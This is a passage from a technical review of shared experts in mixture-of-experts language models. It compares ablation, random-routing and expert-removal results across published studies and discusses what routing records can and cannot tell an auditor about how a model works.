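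$$L(r) = m r^2 + n r + \psi, \qquad r_{\text{best}} = -\frac{n}{2m} \approx 0.31$$

Here $\psi$ collects the effects of all other factors. Models with shared experts clearly outperformed those without, although noise partly hid the pattern in the smallest runs. The loss stayed within 0.001 of its minimum when the proportion of shared experts was between 13 and 31 per cent. This agrees well with DeepSeek's earlier results for one, two and four shared experts out of eight (12.5, 25 and 50 per cent), where only the model with four was slightly worse.

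In *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study of over 300 models, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the same fraction from zero to 83.3 per cent at constant computation per token. They also found a U-shaped loss curve, but with its minimum at a lower fraction, which was 16.7 per cent for training budgets up to about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 8.3 per cent above that. Zhao and colleagues found no such dependence on scale. Tian and colleagues recommend a single shared expert for large training runs, though they consider this choice less important than the proportion of experts that run. Their largest budget was $3\times10^{20}$ operations, about a hundredth of what DeepSeekMoE 16B used, so the recommendation for large models is an extrapolation.

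*OLMoE* (2024), the report on an openly documented MoE model, gives a contrary result. Its developers compared a layer that runs four of 32 routed experts with one that runs a shared expert and three of 31 routed ones. With equal parameters and computation, the version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They attribute this to lost flexibility, because the number of possible expert sets falls from 35,960 to 4,495. They therefore released the model without a shared expert. They still see merit in an expert that runs very often or always, but they think the model should learn to use one that way, which the load-balancing loss currently discourages.

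The number of possible expert sets is a weak explanation for differences in performance when that number is already large. In the DeepSeek runs, increasing the shared experts from one to four cut the possible sets from about 553 million to 487,635, but the loss rose by only 0.003. The splitting experiments in *OLMoE* also show diminishing returns. Increasing the possible sets from 8 to 35,960 improved two benchmarks by around 10 per cent, and a further increase to 4.4 billion added only 1 to 2 per cent. The loss of combinations may therefore have mattered in the 32-expert test but not in layers with finer-grained experts.

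In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) added a shared expert to the OLMoE design. Their training method restricts each document's tokens to one pool of experts, so that a user can later load only the experts for one subject. With all 128 experts available, the shared expert raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from 31.9 to 33.6 per cent. With subsets of 8 to 64 experts, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points. After fine-tuning, the versions with and without the shared expert were within half a point of each other at every size. Wang and colleagues describe the shared expert as an improvement, but their figures support that clearly only for the full model before fine-tuning.

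The *EMO* recipe also balances expert loads over a large batch. According to Li's survey, this method let Qwen3 do without a shared expert. The gain in the full *EMO* model is mild evidence that a shared expert can still be useful alongside large-batch balancing, though the document pools make it an unusual test.

Smaller comparisons also give mixed results. In *Chain-of-Experts* (2025), which covers models trained on mathematics questions, a shared expert helped on a benchmark of physical common sense but made little difference on two others. In *FineRMoE* (2026), removing the shared expert from an MoE model built from a 1.5-billion-parameter dense model worsened results on every benchmark. But the loss without the shared expert was already much higher at the start of training, so part of the gap may come from how the dense model's weights were carried over. *MoE-ViE* (2026) reports that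 in an image and video encoder with 32 experts, one shared expert was generally better than none, and adding more did not help further.

One shared expert thus probably helps a little in most designs. But even if it improves loss only slightly, it could greatly change how the work is divided between shared and routed experts, which an auditor needs to know.

### Routing at random

In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined that division directly. They trained two models, each with 498 million parameters, of which about 121 million are active for each token. Both models have one dense layer followed by 12 MoE layers, each with 66 experts, eight of them active. In one model, two of the 66 experts are shared and the router selects six of the other 64, the same counts as in DeepSeekMoE 16B. The other model has no shared experts, and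 its router selects eight of the 66. Li and colleagues tested both models at 20, 50 and 100 per cent of training.

They began by setting the output of one expert at a time to zero and measuring the rise in perplexity. At all three checkpoints, removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one. Some of that difference is inevitable because a shared expert runs on every token, while an average routed expert in this model runs on about 9 per cent of them, so removing a routed expert leaves most tokens unaffected at that layer.

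The random-routing test affects every token. Li and colleagues replaced the learned router in a single layer with uniform random selection, left all other layers alone, and computed the relative rise in perplexity:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{random}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{learned}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{learned}}}$$

In the early and middle layers, the rise was much smaller in the model with shared experts. Random routing did more damage at each successive checkpoint in the model without shared experts, as one would expect if its experts were becoming more specialised. In the model with them, the damage barely grew between 20 and 50 per cent of training.

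This is the most direct evidence so far on how useful a routing record is for an audit. The test measures how much the model's predictions depend on the recorded choices. If replacing a layer's routing choices with random ones barely raises perplexity, those choices matter little to the model's average output. The layer's record may still be good for classifying inputs, but it explains little about how the model reached its output.

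That conclusion has two limits. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a routing choice that matters only for rare inputs, such as dangerous requests, would hardly affect it. The test also measures only how much the choice between routed experts matters, not what the experts contribute together. If all 64 had learned the same useful function, choosing among them at random would not hurt performance, but removing them all would eliminate that function.

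The gate weights in the random condition also affect the result. If the replacement router gives all 64 experts equal scores and the layer does not rescale them, the selected experts get such small weights that the test nearly removes the routed output as well as randomizing which experts produce it. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore report the weights along with the selection rule.

### How much the layer's output can vary

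Li and colleagues wanted to know why random routing does so little damage, so they measured how far a layer's output moves when the routing changes. Write $y$ for the combined output of all active experts, without the input that the layer adds back, and $y_{\text{sh}}$ for the part from the shared experts, which is zero in the model without them. The expert-induced variance compares the normal output with what the layer would produce if each routed expert ran alone with a weight of one:

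$$\text{ExpertVar} = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\frac{\lVert \tilde y_i - y\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_{\text{sh}} + \mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

It was lower in every layer of the model with shared experts.

The router-induced variance stays closer to what the router would really do. Instead of always taking the highest scores, Li and colleagues drew 256 sets of experts for each token according to the router's probabilities. With $\hat y_m$ for the output from set $m$ and $\bar y$ for the mean of all 256,

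$$\text{RouterVar} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{m=1}^{256}\frac{\lVert \hat y_m - \bar y\rVert^2}{\lVert \bar y\rVert^2}$$

Shared experts reduced this quantity by roughly a factor of ten. The pattern held when Li and colleagues halved or doubled the noise in the selection.

The formula shows one way this can happen. The shared output is the same in all 256 samples, so it cancels in the numerator and remains only in the denominator. Suppose the routed experts produce $(1,\,0.5)$ for half of the samples and $(1,\,-0.5)$ for the other half. The mean is $(1,0)$ and RouterVar is 0.25. Now add a shared expert that always outputs $(2,0)$ for this token. The mean becomes $(3,0)$ and RouterVar falls to $0.25/9$, or about 0.028, although the routed experts' outputs are unchanged.

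A tenfold fall therefore shows that routing controls a smaller fraction of the layer's output, but not that the routed experts have learned less. That fraction is more relevant to an audit, though it is an imperfect guide to routing's importance, because later layers may respond strongly to a small change in a particular direction.

Li and colleagues also prove that no routing policy can change the output by more than a certain amount, for layers whose gate weights sum to one:

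$$\frac{\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2} \le N_r\cdot\text{ExpertVar}$$

When the weights sum to one, any possible output $\hat y$ is a weighted average of the single-expert outputs $\tilde y_i$. The squared distance from $y$ to a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squared distances, which is at most their sum. The guarantee is loose, since with 64 routed experts an ExpertVar of 0.05 would rule out only relative changes above 3.2. It also doesn't cover the models that Li and colleagues trained, whose gate weights sum to less than one.

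### Adding more active experts

If swapping experts barely changes a layer's output, the training loss gives the router little information about which set is best. Li and colleagues argue that this becomes a bigger problem as the number of active experts grows, because the router has more sets to choose from. To test this, they trained models of four sizes and raised the number of active experts from six to ten, counting any shared ones. The table shows how much perplexity fell, so a negative number means the model got worse.

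| Total parameters | Gain without shared experts | Gain with two shared experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.23 | 0.29 |
| 498 million | 1.32 | −0.03 |
| 625 million | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.87 | −0.03 |

The models with shared experts performed better than those without when six experts were active, but their lead shrank or disappeared with ten. Activating the additional experts required more computation in both designs, yet at two model sizes it did not improve the models with shared experts.

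A simpler explanation than poor exploration is that the additional experts have the lowest gate weights, so they may add little next to two shared experts at full strength, however well the router chooses. The remedy that Li and colleagues propose gives some support to their exploration account. Early in training, it fills some of the active places with experts that the router scores very low. Their weights are negligible, so fewer experts contribute meaningfully and the router has fewer real alternatives to distinguish. The remedy lowered perplexity at all four sizes with shared experts, from 21.17 to 20.50 in the largest model. In similar models without shared experts, it changed perplexity by less than 0.1 at three of the four sizes. However, selecting experts at random during training, the obvious way to explore more, raised perplexity in the smallest model from 54.78 to 55.74. Li and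 colleagues attribute this to the instability that random selection causes.

Li and colleagues' explanation is also hard to reconcile with the one in *OLMoE*, and neither accounts for both papers' results. *OLMoE* suggests that a shared expert does harm by leaving too few combinations of experts, while Li and colleagues think there are too many to explore. Their results would predict that sharing helps in a layer with only four active experts, but *OLMoE* reports a slight loss in that case.

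### How far the findings reach

The models are small. The 498-million-parameter pair was trained on about 7.6 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeekMoE 16B has 33 times as many parameters and was trained on 2 trillion. Since shared experts appeared to slow the specialisation of the routed ones, longer training might narrow the gap in the random-routing test. The pair also isn't perfectly matched. The training software required the expert count to divide evenly across processors, so the models without shared experts were trained on a different number of processors and with a different batch size, though the total number of training tokens was about the same.

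The unscaled gate weights favour the shared experts. DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE also leave the routed weights unscaled, so the findings apply most directly to them. In a model that rescales the routed weights to sum to one, the routed part starts out larger and random routing could do more damage. Training may compensate for such differences. *MoE-ViE* reports that multiplying the shared expert's output by different fixed factors hardly changed performance over a broad range, and suggests that the other parameters adjust. Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal reliance on the router, though, so the random-routing test would have to be repeated on models with rescaled weights.

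The earlier DeepSeek test, in which barring the top routed experts hurt DeepSeekMoE 2B more than GShard, seems to show the opposite. But those two models differ in the size and number of their experts as well as in whether they have shared experts, and the test appears to have barred experts in every layer at once. Li and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time, so the remaining layers could compensate for the damage. Their comparison better isolates the effect of shared experts, while the DeepSeek test suggests that many small dependences on routing can add up across a model.

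The clear difference between the two models was in the early and middle layers, so a routing record from a late layer may deserve more weight. Early layers can also tolerate disturbed routing better than late ones in a model without shared experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the highest-weighted active experts at one layer of the released OLMoE model. In the layers tested between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. In layer 15, removing two raised it by 0.155, and removing seven by 0.431. An early layer's tolerance of disturbed routing therefore doesn't prove that a shared expert is compensating. The rest of the network can also compensate, and only a comparison with a matched model or a direct measurement of the shared expert can distinguish the two explanations.

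## Removing experts from released models

Researchers also switch off experts in released models and measure how much worse the models perform. An auditor can use these experiments to learn how much a model relies on its shared and routed experts, and whether the routing record would have predicted the drop in performance.

### Recalling facts with some experts missing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested how well Qwen1.5-MoE recalls facts when only some of its experts run. The model had to complete prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of", which covered twelve kinds of relation. They scored recall by the share of prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most probable next tokens, and by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for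 third and so on.

| Experts running | Answer in top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and top four routed (default) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Shared and top two routed | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared and top routed | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared and second-ranked routed | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared only | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Top two routed only | 0 | 0 |
| Top routed only | 0 | 0 |

Together, the shared expert and the top routed expert score 0.82, although neither scores above 0.03 alone. Suppose an auditor wants to divide the 0.82 between them, and assume that Qwen would score zero with no experts at all, as Mixtral did. If the shared expert comes first, it adds 0.03 and the routed expert adds the other 0.79. If the routed expert comes first, it adds nothing and the shared expert adds the full 0.82. The shared expert's part of the work is therefore 4 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on the order. The usual measure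 of interaction shows that nearly the whole score comes from the combination:

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{shared})-v(\text{routed})+v(\text{neither}) = 0.82-0.03-0+0 = 0.79$$

Averaging the two orders would give the shared expert 52 per cent, but that figure is a convention for splitting joint credit and does not predict the result of either removal.

An expert that scores near zero may still compute something useful. The restrictions seem to apply to all 24 layers at once, so later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. The top-ten score is also zero whether the right answer ranks eleventh or ten-thousandth. The two parts also differ in size, since running the shared expert alone keeps half of the expert computation, while running the top routed expert alone keeps an eighth.

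The most relevant row for a routing audit is the one where the second-ranked expert replaces the top one. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.04, although the shared expert ran throughout, so the router's first choice is essential to this task. Li, Ma and colleagues found that random routing did little harm in the early and middle layers they tested, but they disturbed one layer at a time and measured average perplexity, not the recall of particular facts. The second-ranked expert also has a smaller gate weight, so the swap shrinks the routed output as well as changing its source.

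The treatment of gate weights alone can decide the result of a removal experiment. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small relative of DeepSeek-V2 with two shared experts and 64 routed ones per layer, six of them active. With the same set of experts disabled, perplexity was 17.21 when the remaining gate weights were left unchanged and 258,621.64 when they were rescaled to sum to one. In training, this model's selected weights sum to less than one. If the six selected weights sum to 0.3 and those left after removal sum to 0.1, rescaling multiplies the remaining routed experts' outputs by ten but leaves the shared experts' outputs unchanged. Models trained with rescaled weights, such as Qwen3, degraded most when the router picked replacement experts and the weights were not rescaled. An experimenter who ignores the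 weight rule used in training may therefore measure the effect of wrong weights more than the effect of missing experts.

### General work and specialised work

Li, Wang and colleagues interpret their results as a division of labour in which shared experts do general work, such as recognising Canada as a country, and routed experts refine it to reach "Ottawa". The table is compatible with this, but also with any other arrangement in which the model needs both kinds of expert. It measures only whether the final answer is right, so it can't show which expert recognised the country.

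Their analysis of individual hidden units (neurons) gives more detail. They score a unit by how much its output raises the log probability of the correct token:

$$\mathcal{I} = \log p(x\mid u+g\,v)-\log p(x\mid u)$$

Here $x$ is the correct token, $u$ is the vector entering the layer's experts, $v$ is the unit's output and $g$ is its expert's gate weight. The score covers only the output's direct effect on the prediction, not its effect through later layers. About 75 of the 100 highest-scoring units belong to shared experts, as do about 62 per cent of the top 300. Shared experts hold a sixteenth of the expert units in each layer and half of those that run for a token, so they are overrepresented on either count.

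However, these units are not especially general. Prompts about the same relation tend to use the same shared-expert units, but the overlap between the units used for capitals and those used for languages is typically below 5 per cent. Li, Wang and colleagues list the top five shared-expert units for each of five relations, and all 25 are different. But routed expert 59 in layer 20 is among the five most used for capitals, languages and birthplaces alike. This is nearly the reverse of the proposed division, and in an appendix they call the role of shared experts task-specific. The comparison is uneven, since a routed expert has 1,408 units and could use different ones for each relation. Still, an auditor can't assume that the processing missing from Qwen's routing record is only general grammar or common vocabulary.

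Expert 59 contributes to the answers. When Li, Wang and colleagues suppressed one attention head in layer 19, the average gate weight of the top four experts fell by 54 per cent and MRR fell by 29 per cent. Forcing expert 59 to run "recovered 85% of the original MRR". If this means MRR returned to 85 per cent of its original value, this one routed expert restored about half of the lost MRR.

### Blocking the ten most-used experts

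Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked the ten routed experts that each model used most often for a relation. In their abstract, they contrast a 43 per cent drop in Qwen1.5-MoE on geographic tasks with a 76 per cent drop in OLMoE, and attribute Qwen's resilience to its depth and its shared experts. The detailed results don't support the OLMoE figure, since that model's largest drop on any relation was 46 per cent. On capital cities, OLMoE's MRR fell from 1.0 *to* 0.76, a drop of 24 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 0.71 to 0.40. Qwen therefore had the larger drop on the task used in the abstract to show its resilience.

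Averaging all twelve relations gives a fairer comparison, and it partly rescues the claim.

| Model | Shared expert | Layers | Routed experts in the model | Mean MRR, none blocked | Mean MRR, ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | 24 | 1,440 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| OLMoE | no | 16 | 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral | no | 32 | 256 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Qwen lost much less than OLMoE on average. But Mixtral, which has no shared expert, lost the least, even though removing ten experts takes out nearly 4 per cent of its total and less than 1 per cent of Qwen's. A model evidently doesn't need a shared expert to tolerate this kind of removal.

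Several other differences could explain the gap between Qwen and OLMoE. Qwen has eight more layers, and the two models were trained on different data. Qwen's developers also started from an existing dense model, whereas OLMoE's trained from scratch. Li, Wang and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense network and are therefore alike, which would make each easier to replace. A similar explanation might apply to Qwen. The experiment also has no control that removes ten randomly chosen experts, so it can't show that heavily used experts are more important than others.

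### Testing whether routing statistics predict the damage

Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested that assumption directly in *From Observation to Intervention*. Developers who shrink MoE models often rank experts by a routing or activation statistic and delete the lowest-ranked. This makes sense at the level of single tokens only if the higher-ranked of two active experts usually matters more. To measure how much expert $i$ matters at token $t$, they replaced its output at that layer and token with zero and recorded the change in loss on the next token:

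$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i^{(t)}=\mathcal{L}_t^{(-i)}-\mathcal{L}_t,\qquad \mathcal{L}_t=-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})$$

They examined four statistics. Two of them come from the routing record: an expert's load, and its average gate weight when active. The other two, the size of an expert's activations and their standard deviation, require access to the experts themselves. For each statistic, they took 200 tokens at each of five layers in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which makes 60 combinations. At every token they removed the highest-ranked active routed expert, restored it, and then removed the lowest-ranked. With $D$ for the difference between the two changes in loss, the effect size is

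$$d=\frac{\text{mean of }D}{\text{standard deviation of }D}$$

A useful statistic would have a reliably positive $d$. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more harm at 58 per cent of tokens.

No combination met Engmann and colleagues' standard, which required a t-test p-value below 0.0025 (to allow for 20 tests per model) and agreement from the rank-based Wilcoxon test. Every $d$ was below 0.23. They then ran a control that ranked experts by their gate weights at the token in question instead of by an average over the corpus. It gave one positive result, in OLMoE's last layer, with $d=0.231$ and a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.37. In the control, $d$ did not exceed 0.124 in any layer of Qwen or 0.098 in any layer of DeepSeek.

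They conclude from the control that the experiment had enough data to find a real effect. That conclusion is shaky because the positive result doesn't meet the standard they applied to the other tests. Its t-test p-value of 0.0013 is below the control's threshold of 0.01, but its Wilcoxon p-value of 0.019 is above it. One of the 60 combinations, the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer, gave a similar result, with a $d$ of 0.222 and a passing t-test. They dismissed it as noise because the Wilcoxon test disagreed, so a consistent rule would have accepted both results or rejected both.

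The intervals are also wide, extending about 0.14 on either side of each estimate. With 200 tokens, a true effect of 0.2 would pass the corrected t-test only about 40% of the time, and an effect would have to be about 0.27 to pass 80% of the time. Engmann and colleagues therefore claim only that no statistic is reliably predictive, not that the effects are zero.

The signs of the 60 estimates suggest that some small effects are real. 44 of them are positive, although Engmann and colleagues call the signs inconsistent. For the two statistics from the routing record, 18 of 30 are positive, which is close to chance. For the two activation statistics, 26 of 30 are positive, including all 20 in Qwen and DeepSeek. This evidence is weak, because the combinations are not independent and the average effect for the activation statistics is only about 0.06, but it suggests that measuring what experts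 compute is more useful than counting how often they run.

### What the null result means for an audit

Engmann and colleagues never altered the shared experts, so their result doesn't show how important those experts are. Shared experts can't fully explain the null result, since it also holds in OLMoE, which has none. They may still weaken the link between routing and importance in Qwen and DeepSeek.

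Redundancy among the routed experts is a likely cause in OLMoE. Its earlier layers tolerate the loss of most active experts, so any ranking of those experts will seem to make little difference. However, the averages hide large effects on a few tokens. With seven experts missing in the last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02, but the loss rose by 2.6 or more for the worst-affected 5 per cent of tokens, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 14 or more. An auditor looking for rare behaviour should therefore examine the whole distribution of losses.

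An expert's gate weight predicts how far removing that expert moves the layer's output. Across Qwen's 60 routed experts, the rank correlation between gate weight and this displacement ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 at the layers tested. The correlation between displacement and an expert's importance for the output scores was much weaker, from 0.08 in the first layer to 0.39 at most. Much of the routing record's predictive value is therefore lost between the layer's output and the model's prediction.

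The null result is also narrower than it may seem. It compares experts that are both active at one token, so it sets aside how often each runs. Deleting an expert permanently causes a total loss of roughly

$$n_i\times\text{average }\Delta\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $n_i$ is its load. If two experts matter equally each time they run, the one that runs ten times as often does ten times as much work overall, and its load correctly indicates this. All the test tokens also came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Routing statistics could be more informative about code or harmful requests, or in models with a few large experts.

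In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the router's reliability depends on the token. They kept each model fixed and compared the experts the router chose for a token with other sets of the same size. They scored each set by the probability the model gave, using that set, to the next token of a verified solution. The router's preferences matched these scores well where the model was confident, but were uninformative on the uncertain tokens that decide difficult reasoning problems, where better sets existed. The pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts, and in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, which do not. A high gate weight is therefore less reliable evidence that an expert is useful when the model is uncertain about the next token.

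### Rarely used experts with very large effects

Average results for ordinary experts can hide a few exceptional ones. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a handful whose removal cripples a model. These super experts produce extreme output values, mainly on the first token of a text. The values persist in that token's vector, and later attention layers give the token a large part of their attention. This token, called an attention sink, lets an attention head add almost nothing when no other token is relevant. Without the super experts, the sink disappears and attention in later layers is disrupted.

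| Model | Super experts removed | Average score before | After removal | After removing as many random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 routed | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 routed | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 routed | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 routed, 5 shared | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts in every MoE layer, but they did not make up for the loss of two routed experts, known as super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) confirms this with a stricter control, which removed other experts from the same layers. Removing the two super experts, out of 1,664 routed experts, lowered performance on nine tasks by 8.86 points. Removing just expert 54 of layer 3 lowered it by 5.17 points, although perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. An auditor who relied on perplexity alone would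 have thought this expert nearly dispensable. The paper found no super experts in two other MoE models, OLMoE and Moonlight, so the problem is specific to certain models.

The audit by Engmann and colleagues could not have found these two super experts, because it covered only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the experts are in layers 3 and 4. Its measure would probably have missed them even if it had covered those layers. The audit removed an expert at one token and recorded the loss at that same token, whereas a super expert acts on the first token and affects the loss at later tokens through attention.

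Super experts cannot be identified by their load. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, report that the super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of tokens. They adapted the model to label comments by placing trained vectors before the text, then disabled the least-used half of the experts in each layer. With 200 vectors, the model no longer gave readable answers, and its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.816 to 0.330, the score of an empty answer. When they disabled the same number of experts but kept the three super experts, the score was 0.803. With 500 vectors, the least-used half did not include all three super experts, and the score fell only from 0.828 to 0.812. Neither this model nor gpt-oss-20b, which they also tested, has shared experts. In gpt-oss-20b, where each attention head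 has a built-in alternative to a sink token, removing the super experts did far less harm.

The raw routing record can help auditors find super experts. Su and colleagues found that the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores on the first token and spreads its scores more evenly on other tokens. An auditor could therefore separate the record by token position to list candidates, then remove them one at a time. Removal is necessary because extreme outputs alone don't show that the model depends on an expert. Some experts in the final layers also produce extreme outputs, but removing two of them from DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed perplexity only from 6.31 to 6.32.

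### Removing shared experts

Few experiments on released models remove shared experts and routed ones separately. *FastMMoE* (2025) reports one on DeepSeek-VL2, an image-and-text model with two shared experts. Halving the active routed experts for image tokens, from six to three, left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 72.83 compared with 72.77. Reducing the shared experts as well caused a large decline, especially on tasks that involve reading text in images. This agrees with the removal tests on purpose-trained models, where losing a shared expert did far more harm than losing a routed one. But the experiment covers only image tokens, many of which may need little processing by routed experts.

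The DeepSeek-R1 result is harder to interpret. Five of this large reasoning model's ten super experts are shared, although fewer than one in 200 of its experts are shared, and no routing record would have identified those five. Removing all ten reduced the average score almost to zero, while perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts, fell from 69.37 to 4.02 on a similar set of reasoning benchmarks when it lost its three super experts, so R1's collapse should not be credited to its shared experts. Su and colleagues did not remove R1's shared and routed super experts separately. Their random control is also a poor match for the shared ones, because an expert picked at random is almost always a routed one that most tokens never use. A better control would remove five ordinary shared experts from the same model.

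## Surveys of routing in released models

Most auditors of released models run a model on many texts and look for patterns in the routing record, without removing any experts. Some conclude that a few routed experts do most of the processing on every subject, while others conclude that no expert specializes in a subject. These conclusions depend on which tokens the auditor recorded, and in models with shared experts they cover only the routed part of each layer.

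### A standing committee of routed experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that a small group of routed experts receives most of the gate mass in every subject. They call this group a standing committee and claim that it forms even when a model has shared experts. Of the three models they studied, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts per layer, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE have none. They used questions from MMLU and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law.

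They recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question and averaged them by domain. For expert $i$ and a domain with question set $D$, the average is

$$c_{i,D} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} g_i(x)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the expert's weight at the last token of question $x$. This is gate mass in its averaged form. Shared experts have no such weight, so Wang, Xu and colleagues left them out.

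To find the committee in a layer, they ranked the routed experts within each domain and kept those in the top $k$ in more than 80 per cent of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where $k$ is the number of routed experts that run per token. They then computed the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains. An expert belongs to the committee unless another one does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

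According to the paper's abstract, the committee consistently takes the majority of the gate mass. This holds in the three DeepSeek-V2-Lite layers that the paper highlights, where a committee of three or four experts takes 61 to 71 per cent. In the three OLMoE layers it highlights, the committee takes only 30 to 44 per cent. In the full results, given in an appendix, the committee takes less than a majority in most layers.

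| Model | Shared experts | Committee size | Committee's share of gate mass (median) | Range | Layers with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 1 to 4 | 42% | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 1 to 5 | 40% | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |
| OLMoE | none | 1 to 3 | 28% | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the top $k$ experts of each pair of domains and found an average overlap of 0.87 in all three models. Two random sets of six experts from 64 would have an overlap of about 0.05. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an overlap of 0.87 means that two domains typically share all six leading experts or all but one.

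### How the committee's size determines its share

The committee's share of gate mass adds little to this finding, because it follows mostly from the committee's size. If the same six experts ran every time with equal weights, any four of them would receive 67 per cent of the gate mass without being more important than the other two. The shares in DeepSeek-V2-Lite are close to this baseline.

| Committee size | Share with equal weights | Share in DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
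|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 20.4–23.6% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.5–46.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 44.3–60.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 65.5–70.5% |

This comparison assumes that the shares are fractions of the weight on active experts only. Wang, Xu and colleagues define the weights as a softmax over all experts, but their results fit the narrower calculation better. They report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts have equal gate mass and approaches 1 when a single expert has everything. If $k$ of $N_r$ routed experts share all the weight equally, the coefficient is

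$$1-\frac{k}{N_r}$$

That gives 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 0.938 for Qwen3 and 0.875 for OLMoE. The lowest values they found in any layer are just above these, at 0.909, 0.941 and 0.881. They interpret Qwen3's higher coefficient to mean that a larger pool of experts makes a few of them more dominant. Running eight experts out of 128 instead of eight out of 64 would by itself raise the coefficient by about as much.

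The selection rule can also make a committee smaller when its leading expert is more dominant. In the first layer of OLMoE, expert 49 ranks first in all nine domains, so its mean rank is 1 and its variance is 0. The rule therefore excludes every other expert, leaving a committee of one, with 21.5 per cent of the gate mass. A layer in which three experts exchanged the top ranks from domain to domain would have a larger committee and probably a larger share of the gate mass.

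The case for a common core therefore rests on the overlap between domains, and the overlap may depend on the choice of token.

### Reading only the last token

Prompts for MMLU questions usually end with the same cue for an answer. At that token, the model predicts an answer letter, whether the question is about algebra or contract law. The token's vector is therefore likely to be similar across subjects, and similar vectors get similar router scores. The selected experts can overlap heavily across subjects at this position even if routing differs a lot over the rest of the question.

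Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) raise a related objection in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They suggest that committees may reflect syntax common to short benchmark questions, or processing that the model performs on any input. Their experiments also show that routing on the prompt alone can be misleading. They gave gpt-oss-20b, which has no shared experts, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. In the later layers, the model used nearly the same experts for both texts. Once it began to answer the exam question, its expert use diverged from what it had been on the passage.

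They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four unrelated topics, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers. An auditor who recorded only prompts would have thought the other 20 experts in each layer dispensable. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that gpt-oss is preparing the same kind of opening for every answer. Removing the standard chat formatting reduced the effect, and they found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. They did not test the last token of MMLU questions, so their results make the objection plausible but don't prove it.

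Wang, Xu and colleagues checked whether the committee depends on the exam format. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web passages, which have no common closing cue. The passages were in ten languages, and they sorted them into four language groups instead of by subject. In the 14 layers they report, the committees were still small, with one to four experts and between 12 and 66 per cent of the gate mass.

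However, only eight of the 28 committee places on web text belong to experts that are also in the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance would produce about one match, so some routed experts probably lead on very different kinds of text. Expert 60 in layer 10, for example, forms the whole committee in both tests. But most of the committee's members change with the text, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the committee is a fixed core of the model.

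Committee membership also depends on $k$, the number of experts that run for each token. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on OLMoE with different values of $k$. At $k=6$, the committees included 39 per cent of the experts found at the model's normal setting of $k=8$. At $k=4$ they included 17 per cent, and at $k=12$ and $k=16$ less than 30 per cent.

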